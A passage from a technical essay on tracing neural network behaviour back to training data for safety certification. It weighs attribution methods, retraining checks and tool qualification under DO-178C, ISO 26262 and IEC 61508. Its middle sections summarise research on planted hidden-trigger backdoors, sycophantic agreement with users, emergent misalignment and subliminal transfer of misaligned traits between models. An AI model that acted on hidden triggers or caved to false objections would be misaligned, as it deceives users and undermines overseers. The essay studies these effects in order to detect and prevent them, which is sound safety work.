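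Each window in *MathaMAGICal* also continued from a saved checkpoint on blocks that the model had not yet seen, rather than being a piece of the original run. The windows used 512 blocks per step, while the original run used 64. At 64 blocks per step, a window on the smaller model had an LDS of only 0.08. An assessor would want links for the run that produced the released model, and the good results don't yet extend to that case.

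The retraining check matters because scores can look sensible and still be wrong. The researchers also scored blocks by comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, which takes less compute. Those scores ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as one might expect, but they had almost no correlation with the retraining results.

### Which links survive retraining

The block scores in *MathaMAGICal* were accurate only for the run that produced them. The paper scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a damping constant, and the correlation between any two rankings was at most 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and their top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

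The pattern across families was much more stable. When the skill first appeared, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, while web text was less than a quarter as common. Similar patterns appeared with other seeds and settings. But the same two families were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, and each family's average score was close to zero. The stable pattern shows which families the model is sensitive to, but it isn't enough to tell whether a family helped.

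The likely reason is that many blocks are interchangeable. A single block holds about 17 primitive facts, and thousands of others contain much the same information. Which of them changes the loss at a given moment depends on what the model was just trained on.

The gap between small and large units isn't always so wide. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and recorded how a generator had produced each one. They then compared rankings between training runs:

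| Method | Agreement on single tasks | Agreement on groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Repetition may explain some of the difference from *MathaMAGICal*. Each synthetic task appeared about 24 times on average during training, while each window used its blocks only twice, so the random order of the data had less effect on a task's total influence.

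Single-task scores also contained information that the group labels did not. Some tasks included a misleading shortcut, and Bouadi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring of these and retrained. Performance fell by 0.043 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of shortcut tasks at random lowered it by 0.016, a difference that a team recording only families would have missed.

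A team should measure stability for the model in question by training it with several seeds, scoring the same data each time, and calculating the agreement for documents, blocks and families. It should then submit links at the smallest size that gives stable scores across seeds.

### Deleting a whole family

Since there are only a few families, a team can test each one by deleting it and retraining. *MathaMAGICal* did this from the checkpoint at which the model first solved some of the problems. Each run removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and made eight passes over the rest. The results are the number of problems solved out of 200:

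| Removed | Three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |
| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |

Deleting the worked examples clearly stopped the model from passing the test, but the reason is less clear. They are the only family in the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the ability to handle that format rather than the ability to do arithmetic. This is plausible because, in other results, models that scored up to 99% on arithmetic in a familiar notation solved at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

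The smaller differences are harder to interpret. The data was 43% arithmetic after removing an arithmetic family, 50% after random removal, and 57% after removing web text. The improvement without web text may come only from the extra arithmetic. The order of the four arithmetic families matched their order among the most helpful blocks, but a random ordering of four items would match one time in 24.

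Adding up the scores of a family's members is a poor substitute for deleting the family. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for how each pair of examples interacts. In a group of near-duplicates, the sum of the scores grows in proportion to the group's size, while the extra term grows with the square of that size. Suppose the score for one photograph predicts a 0.01 rise in loss and the extra term adds 0.001. For ten identical photographs, the scores add up to 0.10 and the extra term is also 0.10, which doubles the predicted rise.

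With this term, predictions tracked the results of retraining substantially better on six combinations of dataset and model. The correction still relies on an approximation around the trained network, so it can't be expected to predict the loss of a skill after a whole family is removed.

### What a rebuild changes

Software standards largely settle the choice of unit in advance by naming source code or the software unit as what requirements trace to. Rebuilding the program doesn't change where a link ends. If the tank controller's team switches to another compiler, the object code changes, but REQ_123 still traces to `close_inlet_valve`.

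Changing the batch size is a comparable change to a training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, it almost completely changed how the blocks ranked by importance, even though every block stayed in the dataset.

When someone is investigating a fault in the network under approval, a block-level link only has to be true of that network. That standard works less well for a review, in which someone reads the block and judges whether the link makes sense. If another batch size would have put a different block from the same family at the top of the list, the contents of this block explain little beyond the family it belongs to.

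### One output

Suppose a language model fine-tuned to answer maintenance technicians' questions tells one of them to tighten a bolt to 45 Nm, but the manual specifies 25 Nm. An assessor who asks where the 45 came from needs the training document, with token scores to mark the passage.

The team should start with a text search, since BM25 did well in CATT when the wording was distinctive. It can then rank the fine-tuning documents by attribution. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RepT, that works in the same order as a reviewer would. RepT compares training examples by the network's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the response. It ranks the examples, then marks the influential tokens within a high-ranking one.

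To test RepT, Li and colleagues took three models with seven or eight billion weights and added training examples that taught harmful answers or a hidden trigger. On average, at least 99% of the ten examples RepT ranked highest were added ones. These examples differ sharply from ordinary training data, so a wrong torque value in a maintenance record would probably be harder to find.

To confirm the link, the team repeats the fine-tuning with the same seed but without the suspected documents. If the model stops answering 45, the link holds for this network, which is all the assessor asked about. If it still answers 45, other documents may repeat the error, or the error may come from pretraining. Links to individual pretraining documents are much harder to confirm, so the team may only be able to trace the answer to pretraining as a whole.

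### One recurring behavior

Now suppose the model agrees whenever a technician proposes a wrong value. This habit, called sycophancy, is a poor candidate for links to individual documents. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to remove it by filtering preference data, which records people's choices between answers and is used to train the model. Deleting 30,000 examples with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that it is spread thinly across the data.

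It makes more sense to begin with the training phase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports tests of open models at successive checkpoints. Sycophancy was largely in place by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often had little or no further effect. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were fine-tuning datasets, so a team that looked only at preference data would have missed them.

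After finding the phase, the team can delete that phase's data families one at a time and rerun the phase after each deletion. With eight families, a random control and three seeds, that takes 27 runs. The reviewer then reads the definition of any family whose deletion changes the result, and a sample of its documents.

The effect of a phase can also depend on the one before it. In *MathaMAGICal*, two models went through the same 800-step arithmetic phase after pretraining on data without arithmetic. The model that started with web text solved 26 of the 200 problems, and the one that started with code solved 130. A score for the arithmetic blocks alone could not explain this difference, so the team should also record which checkpoint each phase started from.

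### One release

For each release, the assessor needs an account of everything that went into the network. A matrix with a row for every document would be too long to read, and the next retraining could invalidate its links. Families of documents are a better unit, provided each is narrow enough to have a purpose. "Web text", which made up half the data in *MathaMAGICal*, is too broad.

The parts of a domain coverage model, such as roundabouts or one-way streets, are natural families because each already traces to a requirement. The team can record a family's purpose and the effect of deleting it in the same row. If the runway sign classifier's 275 training pictures fall into 11 parts of 25 pictures each, deleting each part in turn with three seeds takes 33 training runs, and a random control takes three more. The team repeats these 36 runs for the next release. If deleting the night pictures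 used to lower accuracy by 8 points but no longer has any effect, the assessor has a reason to ask for links to individual night pictures.

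## Checking that the links are complete in both directions

A release matrix of data families can omit the behavior that causes an accident even when every cell is filled. For the tank controller, an assessor checks for such omissions by comparing the matrix with a list of functions taken from the program. A trained network has no such list, so completeness must be defined differently for training data.

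In the forward direction, every behavior under assessment must lead to the data that produced it. In the backward direction, every piece of data must lead to a requirement, or the team must show that it is harmless. The three faults that a software audit looks for have rough counterparts:

| Fault in ordinary software | Counterpart in training data | How a team could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan function | Data with an effect that no requirement accounts for | Measure every effect of the data, but nobody can list them all |
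| Dead code | Data on which no behavior depends | Delete it and retrain, but data with no effect alone may matter in a group |
| Untested requirement | A required behavior that nobody has measured | Compare the requirements with the list of measured behaviors |

Of the three faults, only an untested requirement is easy to find, because people wrote down both the requirements and the tests. Structural coverage analysis can look for the other two in a program because the program has a fixed number of lines to run. A network has no comparable fixed number of behaviors to check.

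Gaps are also hard to spot in the forward direction because an attribution method always ranks some training example first, even if the data did not cause the behavior. An attribution matrix therefore never has an empty cell. To find a gap, the team has to check how much of the behavior the links account for.

### The part that no data explains

Even a perfect method would leave part of most behaviors unexplained, as Ilyas and Engstrom show by splitting the prediction error in two. Let *f* be the behavior of a network trained on a given dataset. It varies with the random seed, and *m* is its average over seeds. Let *p* be the method's prediction, which depends only on the data and so is the same for every seed. The error for one seed is

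*p* − *f* = (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*p* − *f*)² = (*p* − *m*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *f*) + (*m* − *f*)²

Now average over seeds. The difference *p* − *m* is constant and *m* − *f* averages to zero, so the middle term disappears:

average of (*p* − *f*)² = (*p* − *m*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)²

The term (*p* − *m*)² is the reducible error, which a better method can bring to zero. The last term is the variance of the behavior between seeds. It is the same for every method, and no training example explains it.

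Nautiyal measured the planted habit at 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 in three BehaviorTrace runs with identical settings, which shows how large this variance can be. The average is 0.70, and the variance is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. A method that predicted 0.70 would have no reducible error, but its typical error would still be about 0.24. A method that predicted 0.60 would have a reducible error of only 0.01. Three runs give a rough estimate of the variance, but it clearly isn't negligible.

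When Vary and colleagues tested a small image classifier, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of training subset. The choice of subset therefore explained 1/(1 + 3.43), or about 23%, of the variance. For their fine-tuned language model, the same calculation gives 84%.

MAGIC removes the variance between seeds by keeping the seed fixed, which makes an exact prediction possible in principle. But if the network under approval has a fault that another seed would have avoided, the data alone does not explain the fault. A complete link should include the seed as part of the cause. The team should also report how often networks trained on the same data have the fault, because this indicates how likely retraining is to bring it back.

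### Fifty documents that state one fact

Redundant data creates a different gap. Suppose fifty documents in the maintenance assistant's fine-tuning data give a bolt's torque as 45 Nm, when the correct value is 25 Nm. Suppose also that a model trained on *k* of these documents gives the wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ. (The formula is invented, but it has the right shape, since each further repetition adds less than the one before.)

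| Documents removed | Documents left | Chance of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 49 | 99.998% |
| 25 | 25 | 99.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 89% |
| 49 | 1 | 20% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Removing any one document lowers the chance by about 0.0004 percentage points, which no test could detect. The fifty individual effects add up to about 0.018 points, but removing all fifty documents lowers the chance by almost 100 points, about 5,600 times as much.

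This makes the check fail in both directions. A forward search for documents whose removal would change the answer finds none. In the backward direction, the team could correctly show that deleting any one of the fifty documents makes no difference, even though together they cause the fault.

An ordinary trace gives a valid reason for a function even when other code does the same job. If two functions in the tank controller both close the valve, a programmer could delete either one without failing a test, but each function still has its requirement number above it.

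One remedy is to divide the credit using Shapley values. A document's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the documents could be added. Each of the fifty documents would get about 2% of the credit, and the shares would add up to the whole effect. But the team couldn't tell from a 2% share that deleting the document would achieve nothing.

The other remedy is to test documents in groups. A billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs, so the team needs a way to guess which documents belong together. A text search for "45 Nm" would work here. Finding documents that teach the same thing in different words is harder. In the CATT benchmark, the standard gradient methods found a smaller share of the right documents when each fact had more of them.

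### What a random sample can miss

Assessors of ordinary software read a sample of the links, so it is natural to propose reading a sample of the training documents. Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of a billion carry an unwanted behavior. Each random draw finds one of them with probability 250/1,000,000,000. For a sample of 10,000 documents, the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0025

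or about 0.25%. The sample would miss all 250 in 399 cases out of 400. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents.

A clean sample still rules out widespread problems. If all 10,000 documents in a sample are clean, the 3/*n* rule of thumb supports a rate of bad documents below 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 bad documents in a billion.

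Whether 250 documents would matter depends on the behavior and the training, but small sets can have large effects in fine-tuning. In the RepT tests by Li and colleagues, the small set of hidden-trigger examples made all three models give the planted response to at least 99.2% of triggered prompts, up from 0%.

Attribution can be a more efficient way to search than random reading, but it has to start from a behavior that somebody has already noticed or thought to look for. It also doesn't yet scale to a billion documents, which is more than 260 times as many as the largest LoRIF index by Li and colleagues covers.

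### Bad advice that makes a model misbehave elsewhere

Emergent misalignment is a good test of completeness because the data and the behavior are about different things. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong career advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of such advice and scored each example's influence on the harmful answers. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained with 12 seeds:

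| Data removed | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest scores | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest scores | Almost 55% |

The scores are clearly informative, since removing the highest-scoring examples helped and removing the lowest-scoring ones made matters worse. They are also informative about the examples in between, since when the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data, higher-scoring tenths generally led to more harmful answers.

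But the top fifth of the data accounted for only 5 of the 45 percentage points because the examples were redundant, like the fifty documents. A random 5% of the examples made the model about as misaligned as the whole dataset did. A forward link to the highest-scoring examples would be correct but would leave most of the behavior unexplained.

The backward direction fails too. Paulo and colleagues found that models trained only on low-scoring examples also became misaligned, so a low score does not mean an example is harmless. They also could not say what made an example influential. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting data by such properties changed the model less than selecting it by score.

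The scores also depended on the model. Two seeds of the same model gave scores that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For automotive advice, scores from most pairs of different models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. A team that switches to another base model can't reuse its earlier findings about which examples matter.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that whether training examples are harmless also depends on the rest of the dataset. They fine-tuned models on datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an "evil" score near 1, on a scale from 0 to 100 scored by another model. Training only on the most influential examples raised the score about tenfold. The surrounding data would have made those examples look nearly harmless in a test of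 the full mixture.

### Tracing the misbehavior back to pretraining

A leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches the model to represent many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. If so, a trace that stops at the fine-tuning data leaves out part of the cause. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the trace beyond that data.

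They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Some features grew stronger after misaligned fine-tuning. One of them normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Artificially strengthening it made an aligned model give harmful answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% when that model was fine-tuned on bad examples.

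The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces. To test the link, they fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature, and 21 of the 23 features grew stronger.

But the behavior did not follow reliably. Even after the researchers cleaned up the human-written documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, in a model that answered incoherently 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents led to harmful answers 4.0% of the time in the same model at the same learning rate.

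Both the content and the form of the data therefore seem to matter, so a link from the behavior to the villain stories alone would be incomplete. Vetter and colleagues also describe their attribution as correlational. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they searched a substitute corpus, and nobody knows whether the models saw those documents. Many teams that build on someone else's pretrained model would face the same obstacle.

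### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A real model has behaved like the maintenance assistant that agrees with a technician's wrong torque value. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate checkpoints. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

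The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. A reviewer would have found almost nothing in it to explain the model's habit of giving in to false objections. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the model give in to a false objection. An automated judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Small groups of pairs had little effect either, since more than 70% of the data could be removed without reducing the habit.

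The cause was how the developers had produced the data. For about half the pairs, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the training taught OLMo 3 to imitate that difference. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

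This is a strong causal link, but it leads to a decision about which two models to use, and no single pair contains that decision. A record of the decision would have given an assessor something to question, much as the recorded reason for a derived requirement does.

The answer also depends on how one measures sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints on other benchmarks. On one that challenges the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, preference training raised the sycophancy rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. On one that checks whether the model echoes a user's opinions, it raised the rate from 79.6% to 81.8%, and a later stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 93.5%. "Sycophancy" is therefore too vague for an entry in a traceability matrix. Each benchmark needs a separate row, and the rows may trace to different stages of training.

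Labeling individual pairs as harmful would be difficult in any case. *From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* found that people in three collections of human preferences somewhat preferred responses that validated the user, on average, and that this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Removing every pair that rewards agreement would therefore also remove examples of the model rightly agreeing.

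### Data that reads as harmless

A reviewer could at least read the sycophancy pairs and question them, but in subliminal learning the data has no visible connection to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

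More worrying traits pass from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher was a misaligned model, its student gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, although the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed solutions with wrong answers or any sign of misalignment.

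Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights cannot move against the teacher's change, and except in rare cases they move partly in the same direction. The hidden signal depends on the shared starting point, and in the experiments, transfer between models failed unless their starting points matched or behaved alike.

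Prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That (2026)*, a model with a preference paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. After training on the paraphrases, a student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

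The backward direction allows a team to show that a document is harmless, but these experiments show that reading the document isn't enough if a related model generated it. Attribution seems like a natural replacement because it scores a text's effects and ignores its apparent subject. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on three models with three animals each. They divided the numbers into tenths by attribution score, trained a student on each tenth, and compared the students from the top and bottom tenths. A difference of 1 equals the gap between a fully trained student and an untrained one.

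EK-FAC's scores for individual tokens separated the two students by 0.25 to 1.30, depending on the model and animal. Scores for whole sequences were much less reliable. In three of the nine cases, EK-FAC's separation was indistinguishable from zero, and on OLMo 3 every method was close to useless for every animal except the dog. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

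For tokens, it worked better to compare the teacher with similar teachers that prefer other animals and mark where their outputs diverge. But a team can build those other teachers only if it knows what kind of trait to vary. Attribution has the same limitation. Its scores measured influence on answers naming a particular animal, so a team that asked about dogs would learn nothing about a hidden preference for owls.

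*Defence against the dark arts of distillation (2026)* reports a method that can identify and prevent such transfer without harming task performance. It also finds the effect in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task, so a team can't assume that only number sequences are risky. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where data and models come from. A traceability matrix would then need an entry for every model that generated training data and for the base model it came from, plus tests of the generating model.

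### Causes outside the dataset

Attribution scores measure how a behavior changes when the training data changes and the rest of training stays the same, so they give no score to causes such as the architecture or the learning rate. If a network misses distant signs because its input layer shrinks every picture too much, the scores will still rank all 275 training pictures, even though none of them caused the failure.

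The training objective can be such a cause. In the sycophancy study, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses without contrasting them with the rejected ones. Sycophancy rose less than half as much as it had with the original objective. Six other objectives that used the contrast produced at least as much sycophancy as the original. Training only on the preferred responses would have reduced sycophancy more than deleting 60,000 pairs did.

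Reinforcement learning makes the boundary of the dataset unclear, because the model generates its own training examples. A rollout in which the maintenance assistant flatters a technician may well cause later flattery, but the model generated that rollout because of earlier training, and the rollout had an effect because it was rewarded. Tracing the flattery only to the rollout would miss both of these causes, just as tracing a software fault only to a line of object code would miss the mistake in the source.

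Often the rollouts are not available. For the stage that raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 percentage points, the developers had released only the prompts and rewards, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* had no text to score.

These causes are in some ways easier to trace than data. People choose the architecture and the objective, and they usually write the reward function or choose the model that supplies the rewards. A team can link each choice to a requirement or a recorded reason, as it would for any design decision. It can also test a choice by changing it and retraining. A complete account of a behavior would then link it to these decisions as well as to data.

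### Completeness for a bounded list of behaviors

A defender of attribution could reply that no standard requires an account of everything a system might do. ISO 26262 requires links only for safety requirements. A team could likewise take a fixed list of dangerous behaviors from its hazard analysis and claim completeness only for that list.

This is the most promising version of the claim, and it removes the need to list every behavior. But the comparison with ISO 26262 is limited, because that standard lets a feature stay outside the traceability chain only if it can't interfere with the safety functions. In a network, listed and unlisted behaviors share the same weights. Emergent misalignment shows that training on career advice can change a model's answers about safety, so the analysis has to include the rest of the training data.

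For the maintenance assistant, a bounded claim would need at least the following:

- *A list from outside.* The behaviors come from the hazard analysis, and each has a defined measurement. "Agrees with a wrong torque value after one objection" is specific enough to test.
- *A measure of how much the links explain.* The team removes all the data it has linked to a behavior, retrains, and divides the fall in the behavior by the amount that training had added. In the bad-advice experiment, the untuned model gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, so the top fifth of the data explained at most 5/40, or one-eighth. An assessor might ask for nine-tenths, and for much less change when the team removes the same amount of data at random.
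- *A statement about chance.* The team reports how much the behavior varies between seeds, since no link will account for that part.
- *Links to decisions.* The architecture, the objective, the reward and the models that generated data each have an entry, with a test wherever the team suspects that a choice affects a listed behavior.
- *Backward tests by family.* The team measures every listed behavior in the networks it retrains without each data family. The 33 runs for 11 families then cover the whole list, however long it is. Deleting every pair of families, to catch two that teach the same thing, would take another 165 runs.
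- *A check with planted faults.* The team adds known bad examples to a copy of the data and counts how many its method finds.

The last of these depends heavily on the choice of method. In the tests by Li and colleagues, at least 96.6% of RepT's 250 top-ranked examples were planted, for both harmful answers and hidden triggers. The best results among six older methods were 29% for harmful answers and 8% for hidden triggers. Such tests support claims only about faults that resemble the planted ones, which sycophancy and subliminal traits do not.

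Concept Influence could help define the entries on the list. Standard influence functions estimate which data affected one output, and the results often reflect that output's wording. Kowal and colleagues instead measure influence on a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a whole concept, such as "evil". In their filtering experiments, this separated harmful from harmless data better than standard influence functions did. A shortcut that only compares each example with the direction was 20 times as fast, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data was very different from the behavior, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model more "evil".

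Even if the team met all these conditions, "harmless" would mean only that the data had no unacceptable effect on the listed behaviors. Suppose the assistant later starts recommending one supplier's bolts, which nobody had listed as a behavior to check. The team could add it to the list, measure it in the networks already retrained without each family, and look for a difference, but only if it had kept those networks.

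## Qualifying the attribution tool and keeping the training records

Every attribution link depends on the software that trained the network and the software that calculated the attribution scores. A mistake in either can make the link wrong even when the attribution method is sound. Assessors have the same worry about compilers, code checkers and test tools, so all three standards have rules for tool qualification, which set out the evidence a team needs before relying on a tool's output. The amount of evidence depends mainly on what a faulty output could cause and whether anyone would notice it.

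### Criteria and levels in DO-178C

DO-178C determines the level of qualification a tool needs, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to achieve it. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accept this approach. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from an industry user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, states that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. A compiler usually doesn't need qualification, because tests of the finished program verify its output.

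For other tools, the level depends on three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, a tool vendor's summary, sets out:

- *Criterion 1.* The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- *Criterion 2.* The tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the team uses the result to justify reducing some other verification or development process.
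- *Criterion 3.* The tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the task the tool performs.

| Criterion the tool meets | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The strictest tool qualification level, TQL-1, has 76 objectives. TQL-5 has 14 and treats the tool as a black box, so the team needs no evidence about its development. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that at TQL-4 the team must also describe everything the tool does and verify that it complies with the description.

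The training software meets Criterion 1, because the weights go into the aircraft. At Level D, a team could argue that tests of the network verify the weights just as tests verify compiled code. That argument is weaker from Level C upward, where DO-178C also requires a review of the code against the low-level requirements, and nobody can review weights.

Qualifying the training software would solve only part of this problem. Pothon's main example of a Criterion 1 tool is a code generator, which translates a design model into source code. Its requirements state every translation rule, so qualification gives confidence that "What is in the model is in the code". Training software has rules for calculating gradients and updating weights, but none for what the network should do with a new picture. The software could follow all its rules and still produce a network that misses signs at dusk. Qualification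 would help against faults in the software itself, such as a data loader that skips every tenth picture without warning.

The qualification level for attribution software depends on how the team uses the scores. Suppose the runway sign team uses attribution to find misplaced boxes in its 275 training pictures. If people still review every picture and the scores only suggest where to start, the software needs no qualification. If the scores replace part of that review, the software meets Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the team also skips the simulated taxi runs in rain because attribution found no harmful pictures, the software meets Criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B, or TQL-5 at Levels C and D.

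Pothon says the level is stricter because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification and a Criterion 2 claim removes one. EASA will not at first accept learned components at Level A or B, so for now the larger claim wouldn't raise the tool's qualification level in European aviation. The team would still have more to prove, because DO-330 requires the team to validate the tool against the credit it claims.

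Dmitriev and colleagues counted the training dataset as part of the high-level requirements, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software includes requirements among the outputs that Criterion 1 covers. On that reading, attribution software that automatically deletes harmful pictures before retraining would need TQL-3 at Level C unless someone checked the deletions.

Pothon describes a way to expand a tool's role gradually. A team first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 for a limited task and keeps the other verification. If records kept over time show that the other verification never finds anything, the team can use those records to support a Criterion 2 claim at TQL-4. For attribution, the records should come from the same training recipe, because accuracy can collapse when the learning rate or batch size changes.

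### Impact and detection in ISO 26262

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, a team rates each use of a tool on two factors, which *Tool Qualification Evidence Generation for Aviation and Automotive* lists as tool impact and tool error detection. Impact is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. Detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

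The two ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TI2, the ratings TD1, TD2 and TD3 give TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL A or B, the standard highly recommends evidence from past use or an evaluation of how the tool was developed. At ASIL C or D, it highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

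The training software is TI2. Tests of the network would catch a gross failure but probably not the skipped pictures, so TD2 or TD3 seems right. Attribution software is also TI2 if the team relies on it to find faults, and its detection rating depends on the kind of error. If it wrongly links a fault to harmless pictures, retraining without them exposes the mistake. If it misses a harmful picture, there is no link to test, and only some other check can find the fault. The team can argue for TD1 or TD2 if it keeps those other checks, but if it drops them because attribution found nothing, the rating is TD3, and therefore TCL3.

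### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what their output can affect. According to The 61508 Association, a T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can hide a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces something that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, including its data. Training software is therefore T3 whether an assessor regards weights as code or as data. Attribution software is T2, or T3 if it selects the training data.

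The tool's class stays the same whether attribution replaces other verification or supplements it. The difference matters when the team assesses, as another rule requires, how much it relies on each T2 or T3 tool and how the tool could fail. According to BSI, the draft third edition keeps specific requirements for support tools.

| Use of the tool | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
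| Training software produces the weights | Criterion 1: TQL-1 to TQL-4 for Levels A to D | TCL2 or TCL3 | T3 |
| Attribution suggests where to look, and the full review continues | No qualification | TCL1 | T2, with little reliance |
| Attribution replaces part of the data review, and other checks continue | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TCL1 or TCL2 | T2, with moderate reliance |
| Attribution justifies dropping other checks | Criterion 2: TQL-4 at Levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | TCL3 | T2, with heavy reliance |
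| Attribution selects the training data, and nobody checks the selection | Criterion 1, if the data counts as requirements | TCL2 or TCL3 | T3 |

The entries for training and attribution are based on the standards' general rules, and an assessor could reasonably disagree with some entries, especially the detection ratings.

### What the qualification file would hold

The acceptance test for a link checks the results for one network, while a qualification file has to show that the attribution software works wherever the team plans to use it. The file starts with the tool's operational requirements. In guidance it has since cancelled, the FAA (2003) said these requirements should cover the tool's functions and operating environment, including what the tool will not do and how the team will make up for that. A requirement for the runway classifier's tool might be "for training recipe 4, predict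 the change in the miss rate after removing up to 14 pictures, to within a factor of two".

DO-330 requires the team to check that the tool meets these requirements and that the requirements are sufficient for the credit claimed. The second check is harder for attribution. A tool might correctly predict the effect of every small removal and still not support the claim that the dataset contains no harmful pictures, because 20 redundant pictures with the same fault could all score near zero.

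The file also needs a list of known limits. Pothon notes that DO-330 requires an analysis of known problems at every level, even when the tool's vendor supplies no data. For MAGIC, the list would include its failure over the full training run in *MathaMAGICal*. The file should therefore limit the tool's use to training windows of a length validated by retraining.

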